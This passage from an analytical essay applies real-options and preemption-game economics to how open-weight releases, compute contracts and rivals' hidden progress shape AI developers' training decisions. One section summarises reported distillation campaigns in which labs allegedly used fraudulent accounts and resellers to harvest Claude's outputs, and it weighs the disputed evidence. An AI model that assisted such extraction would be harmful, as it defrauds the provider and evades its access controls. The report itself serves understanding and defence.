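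*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment affects the whole economy, suggests a similar effect from a different kind of uncertainty. Investors who are unsure how much work AI will be able to automate with a given amount of computing can become more cautious and invest less.

In some financing deals, lenders can rely on the value of the chips as well as on the developer's revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes reports of a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A separate company would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom would support the chips' residual value, protecting the lenders first in line for repayment against a fall in the price of used chips.

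Suppliers that borrow to build data centres take on some of the same risk. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler thinks large cloud companies face little immediate danger (EconoTimes, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*, 2026). He considers companies that specialise in computing power more exposed if shortages ease, because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand for leased capacity. Oracle told investors in November 2026 that its contract with OpenAI, worth about $300 billion, was fully funded (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026).

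### Computing power bought years ahead

Data centres take a year or two to build, so developers reserve much of their computing power long before they know which open models they will compete with. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described having to commit this early, without knowing the overall demand for AI, as a "real dilemma". Open releases are one of several things that make that demand hard to predict.

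Amodei gave an example in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic had begun the year with about $10 billion in annualised revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but with fivefold growth it would reach only $250 billion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing power in expectation of tenfold growth, it would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion.

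Anthropic has since committed to spending $900.9 billion, most of it on computing, according to its November filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter. About half the total is due by the end of 2030.

The contracts differ in how easily Anthropic could leave them:

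| Supplier | Commitment | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Serious breach by the supplier |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Serious breach by the supplier |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Serious breach, or late delivery of some parts |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side |

The first three amounts come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) describes the exit terms for those contracts. It classifies about two thirds of Anthropic's signed computing contracts, by value, as non-cancelable. Your AI Reference (2026) reports the SpaceX terms from CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus.

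Anthropic can end its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, which costs less than $4 billion, so it keeps most of the option to wait. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic can't count on having the chips when it needs them.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less in return. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years. Those customers can't leave immediately if a better free model appears, so they take on some of the risk. Customers also have their own reasons to hold back. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies real-options theory to companies deciding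 when to adopt AI.

OpenAI's commitments are about as large, but outsiders know less about them. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, most with no disclosed cancellation terms. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion, and in a July presentation it raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

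Some of the largest announcements may be closer to options than to firm purchases. The Decoder reports that OpenAI announced partnerships in 2025 for more than 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that many details are unclear. Amodei estimates that a gigawatt costs roughly $10–15 billion a year. At that rate, running 30 gigawatts would use up the $856 billion in two to three years.

### How much to reserve

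Uncertainty affects the size of these purchases as well as their timing. Pindyck, in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, found that when a firm can't undo an investment, even moderate uncertainty about future demand makes its optimal capacity much smaller. Similarly, EconoTimes reports that Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected.

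Reserving too little computing power can also lose customers, who may go elsewhere if they can't get enough capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says this spending turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. Some of that capacity presumably also brought in revenue that Anthropic would otherwise have missed, so only part of the swing is a cost of having planned cautiously.

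### When the contracts are already signed

Once a developer has signed a contract for computing power, uncertainty about open releases has much less effect on whether it trains. Suppose it already owes 2 of the 2.5 that training costs and has no other use for the chips. It owes the 2 whether or not it trains, so only the remaining 0.5 affects the decision. Leaving out the 2, training at once yields an expected 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while waiting yields 2.15, so a developer that would have waited if it had not signed should now train immediately. The option to wait is therefore most valuable when a developer is deciding how much computing power to reserve, which may be years before it decides what to train.

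Weaker demand than expected can lead a company to do more training. In Amodei's simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing power. Half of that computing power serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand falls short, the company uses the idle chips for research and trains stronger models, but earns less.

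Whether a free model has this effect depends on how it hurts sales. With Amodei's figures, suppose it reduces the company's revenue by a third, either by taking a third of its customers or by forcing it to cut prices by a third while use stays the same:

| Billions of dollars a year | As planned | A third of customers leave | Prices fall by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 150 | 100 | 100 |
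| Computing power for customers | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| Computing power for training | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| Profit | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The company loses its profit whether customers leave or it cuts prices to keep them, but it has spare chips for training only if they leave. If it cuts prices, it has to handle as much usage as before for less money.

The extra training can't continue indefinitely, because a company with too little revenue will struggle to raise money and reserve computing power for later years. But a developer with multi-year commitments may keep training at full scale long after open models have made new contracts unattractive.

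## Training decisions when rivals' progress is hidden

The publisher of an open-weight model knows how good the model is before releasing it and chooses when to release it. A closed developer deciding whether to train has to guess how good the unreleased model is, but it can learn from what the publisher has and hasn't done so far.

### Learning from silence

Suppose training a new model costs a closed developer 2.5, and the model will earn 6 if its open rival is weak and nothing if the rival is strong. If *p* is the chance that the rival is strong, expected revenue is 6 × (1 − *p*), which covers the training cost only if *p* is at most about 58%. The developer initially puts *p* at 60%, so it would lose 0.1 on average by training, and it holds off.

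The developer also knows that a strong rival has a 50% chance of releasing its model within three months, while a weak one would have nothing to release. Out of 100 cases, the rival is strong in 60 and releases within three months in 30 of those. The rival releases nothing in the other 70 cases, and it is strong in 30 of them. After three months without a release, the developer therefore lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival is strong from 60% to 43%. It now expects a profit of 0.93 and trains. If the wait has used up a fifth of the selling period, it still expects a profit of 0.24.

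Silence is reassuring here only because a strong rival is more likely than a weak one to have released something by now. Other assumptions give other results:

| Strong rivals that release within three months | Weak rivals that release within three months | Belief that a silent rival is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |

In the last row, weak publishers release what they have quickly and strong ones take longer to finish, so a long wait without a release means the closed developer is more likely to be facing a strong rival.

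A strong publisher that hopes to learn from the closed model's outputs might keep quiet so that the developer trains it, which limits how much anyone can learn from a publisher's silence. If all 60 strong publishers did this, silence would carry no information, the developer's belief that the publisher is strong would stay at 60%, and the developer wouldn't train. But if just five of the 60 released their models, the belief after silence would fall to 57.9% and the developer would train, so the other 55 could hide successfully.

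### When a closed competitor may get there first

A developer can learn from rivals' silence only if it has time to wait. In the earlier example with equal odds of a weak and a strong free model, training at once was worth 0.5 and waiting for the release was worth 1.15. If there is also about a 57% chance that a closed competitor will enter during the wait and take the whole market, waiting is worth 43% of 1.15, or about 0.5, the same as training at once. If the chance is higher, the developer should train immediately.

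This depends on the competitor taking nearly everything. If a developer that came second could still earn half as much, waiting would be worth 0.58 even if the competitor were certain to move first, so the developer would have no reason to hurry.

The threat of another open release works differently. A closed competitor takes the market only from a developer that is late, while a strong free model also takes it from one that trained early:

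| Threat during the wait | Value of training now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 20% chance that a closed competitor takes the market from a late developer | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 20% chance of a further free model that ends the developer's revenue either way | −0.1 | 0.92 |

A developer that waits hasn't yet spent the 2.5 when the free model in the bottom row appears. Fear of a closed competitor is therefore a reason to train sooner, while fear of a better free model is a reason to wait, unless the developer can keep its early customers because switching would be costly for them.

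### Rivals with hidden costs

Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, worked out how much a firm should hurry if it can't tell how close its competitor is to investing. In their model, two firms can each pay a one-off cost to receive an income that varies unpredictably, but only the first to invest gets the income. Each firm knows its own cost, but knows only how likely different costs are for its rival.

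In the real-options formula given earlier, a firm with no rival waits until the project's value *V* is *β*/(*β* − 1) times its cost *I*. Lambrecht and Perraudin show that a firm with a rival should invest once

*V* ≥ *I* × (*β* + *h*) / (*β* + *h* − 1).

The new term, *h*, measures the threat. When the project's value rises by 1% to a new high, the chance that the rival invests during that rise is about *h*%. With *β* at 2, the value it had earlier for an asset like an oil field, the formula gives:

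| Threat from the rival (*h*) | How many times its cost the project must be worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.11 |

The threat shortens the wait, but a firm never invests at an expected loss, because the multiple never falls below one.

Uncertainty about a rival's costs preserves some of the value of waiting. If two firms have the same cost and both know it, the race to be first eliminates that value, because each invests as early as it can without losing money. A firm that doesn't know its rival's cost has less reason to move so early. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's calculations, a firm with no rival waits until the project is worth 1.56 times its cost. Two rivals whose possible costs vary widely wait until it is worth about 1.30 times its cost, and the average firm keeps 30% of the value that cooperation would have given it. If their costs are probably very similar,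 they wait only until 1.04 times, and the average firm keeps 4%.

A firm in this model also learns from its rival's decision not to invest, but only when income from the market reaches a new high. The rival's costs must then be higher than the firm had thought, so the firm sees the rival as less of a threat and its own value rises.

Lambrecht and Perraudin illustrate their model with Wal-Mart, which built discount stores in towns too small to support two. In AI, the first developer to train a frontier model doesn't shut out its rivals, because a developer that comes second can usually overtake the leader within months. The pressure to move first is therefore weaker than the formula implies.

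### Progress that builds up in secret

A developer also has to decide how long to keep improving a model before releasing it. Suppose a laboratory can release its model now and earn 8, or improve it for another month and earn 10, or only 4 if a rival releases first. The laboratory should wait as long as the chance of a rival releasing first is below one third. Early on, it might put the chance at 20% and wait. A few months later, the rival has had more time to make progress, so the laboratory might put the chance at 40% and release what it has.

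Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, proved that this pattern can be an equilibrium. In their model, two firms make improvements of random size at random times, and neither can see the other's. Either can end the race by patenting what it has, which gives it an advantage over the other. Each firm patents once its invention is good enough, and its standard falls over time because the rival has probably made more progress.

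Under certain conditions on the payoffs, they also found that the race lasts longer on average when progress is private. If each firm can see the other's progress, fear of coming second makes both willing to patent a weaker invention, which adds to the fear. Their standard for what to patent quickly falls to a level that secretive firms would approach only after a long time. But even secretive firms stop too early for their own good. If each firm's payoff depended only on its own invention, two cooperating firms would keep improving for longer.

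A rival's silence therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's, the rival has a fixed cost, so a firm worries less when it sees the rival hold back. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's, the rival keeps improving, so a firm worries more as time passes. Which one fits an open-weight publisher depends on what the closed developer already knows about the publisher. Silence is reassuring if nobody knows whether the publisher can build a strong AI model at all, but if it has a record of regular releases, silence means the next one is getting closer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after announcing Kimi K3, so a closed developer has little reason to relax after three months without a Moonshot release.

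Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, studied rivals that become able to move at random, secret times and reveal themselves only by moving. They too found that private information tends to reduce the profit firms lose by rushing. But according to *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (2025), when rivals are alike and the winner takes everything, they compete away the whole profit no matter how much of their information is public.

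### Hidden starts and hidden failures

Firms in these models find out as soon as a rival invests or patents, but a training run is harder to see. Outsiders can read about Anthropic's computing contracts in its stock-market filing, but not which AI model the chips are training. A closed developer may therefore wait for more information without knowing that a competitor has already started training.

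*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two firms that can each study a risky project before launching it, without seeing what the other learns or does. Bai concludes that hidden moves strengthen the incentive to move first, and that firms tend to learn less before acting. Firms that start out fairly optimistic may decide immediately, even if research is free, because doing the research gives the rival time to move first. Secrecy can therefore lead developers to start training sooner, even though it can also delay releases, as Hopenhayn and Squintani found.

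Rivals can also hide their failures. Suppose a new training method has a 50% chance of working, and there is a 50% chance that a rival has tried it. If the rival had succeeded, it would have released a model. It hasn't, so the chance that the method works falls to one third. A developer that appears to be the first to use a method should therefore ask whether others have tried it and given up. Economists call this the winner's curse. In related work that Bai describes, firms respond to it by gathering more evidence before they invest, which slows the race.

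A developer may wait for a rival to take the risk first. Lambrecht and Perraudin give the example of an oil company that puts off drilling to see whether a neighbouring firm strikes oil. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that AI companies can delay deployment for the same reason, although a strong first-mover advantage leads them to deploy too early instead.

### When announcements deter and when they spur

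A rival can remove this uncertainty by announcing its progress. The effect on a closed developer's decision to train is hard to predict, because the announcement reveals both that a method works and that a competitor already has it. Suppose the developer believes that a new method has a 40% chance of working and that the resulting model would earn 6 if it does. Expected revenue is 2.4, less than the 2.5 cost of training, so the developer doesn't train. Then a rival demonstrates that the method works. If the rival's model leaves 4 of the 6 for the developer, training now yields a profit of 1.5, and the announcement has caused a training run. If it leaves only 2, training would lose 0.5, so the developer still doesn't train.

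A developer that was already sure the method would work learns from a rival's success only that it has a competitor, so it has more reason to give up. Some economists have focused on how a rival's success can encourage a developer. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model in which one firm's early success always helps its opponent by showing that the task is easier than the firms had thought.

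The effect of a rival's announcement also depends on how far along the firm hearing it is. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models firms that need an intermediate breakthrough before they can finish an invention. A rival's breakthrough discourages a firm that hasn't made its own, because it is now behind, but a firm that has made its own learns that the race is close and speeds up. By this reasoning, the announcement of a strong open-weight model should discourage a newcomer with no model to sell and lead a closed developer with a nearly finished model to speed up.

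Kocourek found that a firm reveals a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already revealed one. Cost matters because the rival saves money by slowing down. The firm also becomes less willing to reveal a breakthrough over time, as it grows more confident that its rival has had one too and would respond by speeding up. Gill (2004) gives another reason to disclose in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*. Publishing early results can help a rival technically, but it also shows that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the rival to drop out.

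Kim and Poggi (2025) found in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs that would help others finish sooner.

### Claims that nobody can check

An announcement changes a rival's plans only if the rival believes it. In the earlier example, the developer is about to train after three months of silence, and the publisher is strong in 30 of the 70 remaining cases and weak in 40. If every publisher wanted to stop the training and could announce a strong model without expense or penalty, all 70 would announce one, whether or not they had one. The developer would learn nothing from the announcement, still put the chance that the publisher is strong at 43%, and train anyway.

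The announcement fails to deter the developer from training if too many weak publishers bluff. If all 30 strong publishers and 21 of the 40 weak ones announce, 59% of the announcements are true, which is just enough to deter the developer. If 22 weak ones announce, the share falls below 58% and the developer trains.

A penalty for lying can make claims credible. If a weak publisher would gain 3 by stopping the developer but lose 5 by being caught bluffing, it will tell the truth as long as the chance of being caught is above 60%. Letting outsiders use the model makes exposure very likely. A publisher's own benchmark scores are less convincing, since open models have tended to do better on public tests than on private ones.

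Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow. Closed developers could check the model's quality almost immediately because customers were already using it, but they could not verify whether or when the weights would be published. Suppose an upgrade would cost a closed developer 2.5 to train, and would earn it 6 if Moonshot kept the weights private and nothing if Moonshot published them. The developer should train only if it puts the chance of publication at about 58% or less. But Kimi K3 was already competing as a cheap paid service before its weights came out. If that competition alone reduced the upgrade's earnings from 6 to 4, the limit would fall to 37.5%.

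Moonshot has a reason to keep its promises to release model weights, because closed developers will ignore its next promise if it breaks one. It kept its later promise to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an announcement like this changed anyone's plans. By the start of September, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1, which scored as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro later did. Training can take months, so Anthropic had probably started before Kimi K3 was announced in July. If so, the announcement could at most have changed the release date, even though the timing makes Fable 5.1 look like a quick response.

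### Safety warnings as clues about progress

A laboratory can reveal its progress without meaning to. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. Competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models this problem with two laboratories.

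Laboratory A may have found verifiable evidence that its technology is dangerous. It also knows whether its research is advanced. It can publish a warning, which helps defenders, or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger exists but doesn't directly show how advanced A is. Laboratory B sees whether A has issued a warning and then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up, which Ding calls "pursuit".

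B gains more from pursuit if A is advanced, as long as B still has a chance of catching up. A confirmed danger makes pursuit riskier, however. Two probabilities determine what B does:

- *q* is the chance that A is advanced, given that it has found a danger.
- *u* is the chance at which B would be indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its schedule.

If B gains 10 from catching up with an advanced laboratory, gains nothing from catching up with any other, and loses 4 by speeding up, including the added risk, then *u* is 0.4. Ding proves that warnings lead to pursuit only if *q* is greater than *u*.

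A gets a benefit *b* from warning, which includes protection against an accident and any outside reward. Preparing the warning takes resources, and the amount varies from case to case. If B then speeds up, A loses *K*_H if it is advanced and a smaller amount, *K*_L, if it isn't. Advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they stay silent more often. B knows this, so after a voluntary warning it estimates the probability that A is advanced at less than *q*.

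If B always pursued, so few advanced laboratories would issue warnings that pursuit would no longer pay. If B never pursued, enough of them would issue warnings to make pursuit worthwhile. The result is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which B pursues with a probability that leaves it indifferent:

*x* = *b* / *b*†, where *b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*).

If *b* is larger than *b*†, B always pursues. With *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K*_H = 2 and *K*_L = 1,

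*b*† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8.

If *b* is 1.4, B pursues after half of all warnings. Suppose the cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. A larger benefit from warning then has these effects:

| Benefit of warning (*b*) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced |
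|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 8% | 18% | 50% | 40% |
| 2.1 | 12% | 27% | 75% | 40% |
| 2.8 | 16% | 36% | 100% | 40% |

The first two columns of percentages count only laboratories that have found a danger. Rewarding warnings leads these laboratories to issue more of them, but it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. An observer who looked only at which laboratories issued warnings would miss the second effect, because the share of those laboratories that are advanced stays at 40%.

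Compulsory warnings would reveal more about progress than voluntary ones. If A had to publish every danger it found, B would put the probability that A was advanced at 60% and would always speed up. A confidential channel to defenders has the opposite effect, and in Ding's numerical example it cuts the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 61% to 8%. Even without such a channel, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if A receives no outside reward for them, because A would then warn only when the added protection outweighs the risk from pursuit.

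If A's lead is too large to overcome, news that A is advanced instead discourages B, as in models where firms announce breakthroughs to make rivals give up.

OpenAI expanded its restricted-access programme for cybersecurity a week after Anthropic's warning, but it had been running the programme since February, and Ding doesn't claim that the warning made OpenAI hurry. Anthropic had also published benchmark results, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. There is better evidence of a response in mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A rumour is hard to verify, but acting on one makes sense if an attempt costs much less than training a new model.

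### Whether knowing more speeds up a race

Several papers model how AI races change when competitors can see each other's progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances by skimping on safety. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the team with the highest score in this model wins, and its safety level determines the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider states competing to use a dangerous military technology. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance, and both risk a disaster if capabilities get ahead of safety.

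The models give different answers:

| Model | Effect of knowing more about rivals |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Greater danger, because teams take more risks to win |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Less competition if rivals find they are far apart, more if they find they are close |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | Earlier patents on weaker inventions |
| Kocourek | Less effort from a firm that is behind, more from one that is level |
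| Fudenberg and Koh | Easier for both firms to hold back |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether rivals can respond to each other over time. In a race that ends with a single winner, a firm may hold back because it is unsure of its rival's progress, and learning that the race is close removes that restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can keep adjusting its speed, so one can hold back if it expects the other to do the same. But if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, each has to worry that the other is secretly moving ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit.

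Kocourek has since extended his patent-race work in a 2026 paper with Kováč, which Ding describes as working out when a firm can discourage a rival by revealing its progress. Ding also cites *The simple game theory of AI race* (2026), by Biais, Landier and Vives, among models in which limits on what rivals can observe affect how much risk they take. In Ding's own model, the laboratory instead chooses what its rival finds out.

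Commercial training decisions probably depend most on how close the rivals are. The leading closed developers often overtake one another, so they would probably train faster if they knew more about each other's progress. But a developer that learned it was a year behind would have more reason to stop.

### Adding open weights

The formal models that include open weights mostly leave out hidden progress. In jessicata's formulas, everyone knows how good the free model is. In the release-timing game by Zhang and colleagues, the open-weight option stays a constant, known distance behind the frontier. The patent-race models and Ding's model include hidden progress but no competitor that gives its product away. The races in Armstrong and colleagues and in Emery-Xu and colleagues also lack such a competitor. To apply any of these models to open-weight releases, we have to change the players' payoffs.

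The winner of a patent race keeps the prize, but an open release can destroy most of a closed developer's revenue from winning without giving the publisher the same revenue. If a free model will soon match the winning model, a closed developer gains less by finishing a month before a closed rival, so both have less reason to rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A free model close behind the leaders doesn't change that chance, but it makes winning less profitable.

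An open-weight rival makes it harder for closed firms to hold back, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Two closed firms might each slow down if each could verify that the other had too. An open-weight publisher that kept going would narrow their lead and lower the price they could charge. They could test its latest model as soon as the weights came out, but they couldn't see its next one.

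Ding's model needs less adjustment, because B can be an open-weight publisher. A free model might cost an advanced laboratory more revenue than a paid one would. If that raises *K*_H from 2 to 3, the chance of pursuit falls from 50% to 30%. With more to lose, advanced laboratories would be more reluctant to issue warnings at any given chance of pursuit, so B has to pursue less often to remain indifferent. B may also gain less from catching up if it doesn't sell the model. If that raises *u* to 0.6 or more, B won't respond to warnings.

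## How open weights and copying change the cost of catching up

The revenue calculations so far have held the cost of training fixed. But an open release can make the next model cheaper to train, because another developer can start from the published weights and reuse the methods that came with them. If that developer saves more on training than it loses in revenue from the lower price ceiling, the open release makes training more profitable.

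### A follower enters and a leader cuts back

Suppose a follower is considering a model worth *w* a day to each of *n* customers over *m* days, which would cost *C* to train from scratch. An open release then raises the free model's value from *u* to *u*′ and saves the follower *s* in training costs. The follower should train if

*nm*(*w* − *u*′) ≥ *C* − *s*.

The release has raised the profit from training if *s* is greater than *nm*(*u*′ − *u*), the revenue lost to the lower price ceiling.

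A leader already sells a model worth *v*₁ and could train one worth *v*₂ at a cost of *C*ʟ. It has less to learn from the release, so its saving *s*ʟ is probably small. If *a* is the value of the best rival model, free or paid, the leader should upgrade if

*nm*(*v*₂ − the larger of *v*₁ and *a*) ≥ *C*ʟ − *s*ʟ.

A free model worth less than *v*₁ doesn't directly affect this decision, but it can lead a follower to enter with a model worth more than *v*₁.

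In this invented case, the follower has 500,000 customers in a country where the leader doesn't sell, and its model would be worth $12 a day. The leader has a million customers elsewhere, a model worth $10 and a possible upgrade to $13 that costs $250 million. Sales last 100 days:

| | Before the open release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the free model, per day | $6 | $9 |
| Follower's highest price at home, per day | $6 | $3 |
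| Follower's revenue at home | $300 million | $150 million |
| Follower's training cost | $400 million | $100 million |
| Follower's profit at home | −$100 million | $50 million |
| Leader's return on the upgrade | $300 million | $100 million |
| Leader's return minus training cost | $50 million | −$150 million |

The release halves the follower's revenue but saves it $300 million, so the follower trains its model regardless of what the leader does. It then offers that model, which is worth $12, to the leader's customers too. Against that competition, the leader's upgrade could earn only $1 a day per customer, so the leader cancels it. The best model on sale is now worth $12 instead of $13, even though a new developer has joined the market. Without the follower's model, the free model would have left the leader's return at $300 million.

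The follower may not get all of the saving. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model in which one developer's openness makes a later entrant's AI model cheaper to adapt, but the company adapting it keeps the saving. That company's experience with the first developer's AI model also makes it cheaper to stay with that developer.

### What a follower saves

Published weights can save a follower nearly all the computing if it only wants to adapt a model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model trained from scratch. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, which adapts Meta's Llama to South-East Asian languages, took about 76,000 GPU-hours, just over 1% as many. A follower that wants to beat the model it starts from will save a smaller share.

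Published methods also make catching up easier. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how people break records in a field. In its model, anyone can refine the best solution if it is public, but if its owner keeps it private, others can't examine or refine it, so they need a rarer leap to beat it.

But access to methods doesn't remove the cost of research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Even a follower that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. Epoch AI therefore doubts that borrowed methods can make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times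 as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### DeepSeek's published costs

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a follower that trained cheaply. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3, the base model for R1, at $5.576 million. This covers 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, accounts for $5.328 million of the total.

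DeepSeek later reported spending about $294,000 more to turn V3 into R1, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so another developer with the same skills could have avoided 95% of the combined computing cost by starting from them. The reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax's M1 was also inexpensive, at about $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

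The V3 figure covers only chip rental for the final training run, so it excludes salaries and earlier research and test runs. The R1 figure excludes the cost of training V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek also used A100 chips to prepare a smaller prototype.

Most of these costs are DeepSeek's own figures, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned them. Estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder. They may differ so much partly because they count different things. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used V3's size and the amount of training data to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for the final run, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The reported cost of that run is therefore plausible, but it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would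 have to spend to reach the same point.

### How selling a model can shorten its lead

A follower can also learn from a model whose weights stay private. In distillation, the follower sends that model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. A closed developer therefore supplies its rivals with training material whenever it sells access. If copying lets a free model match the earlier $250 million upgrade on day 120 instead of day 180, it costs the developer $180 million.

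In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, computer vision |
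| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the labs had used services that resell access. It traced the accounts through IP addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

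Taboga calls the accusations contested and unadjudicated, and says Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied in 2025 that R1 depended on rivals' outputs, but that denial came before Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add them deliberately.

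The dispute grew in July, when the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came out too late for K3 to have been trained on its outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

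### How much copying shortens the lag

Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't show how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. The other two labs together could have collected 150–400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data.

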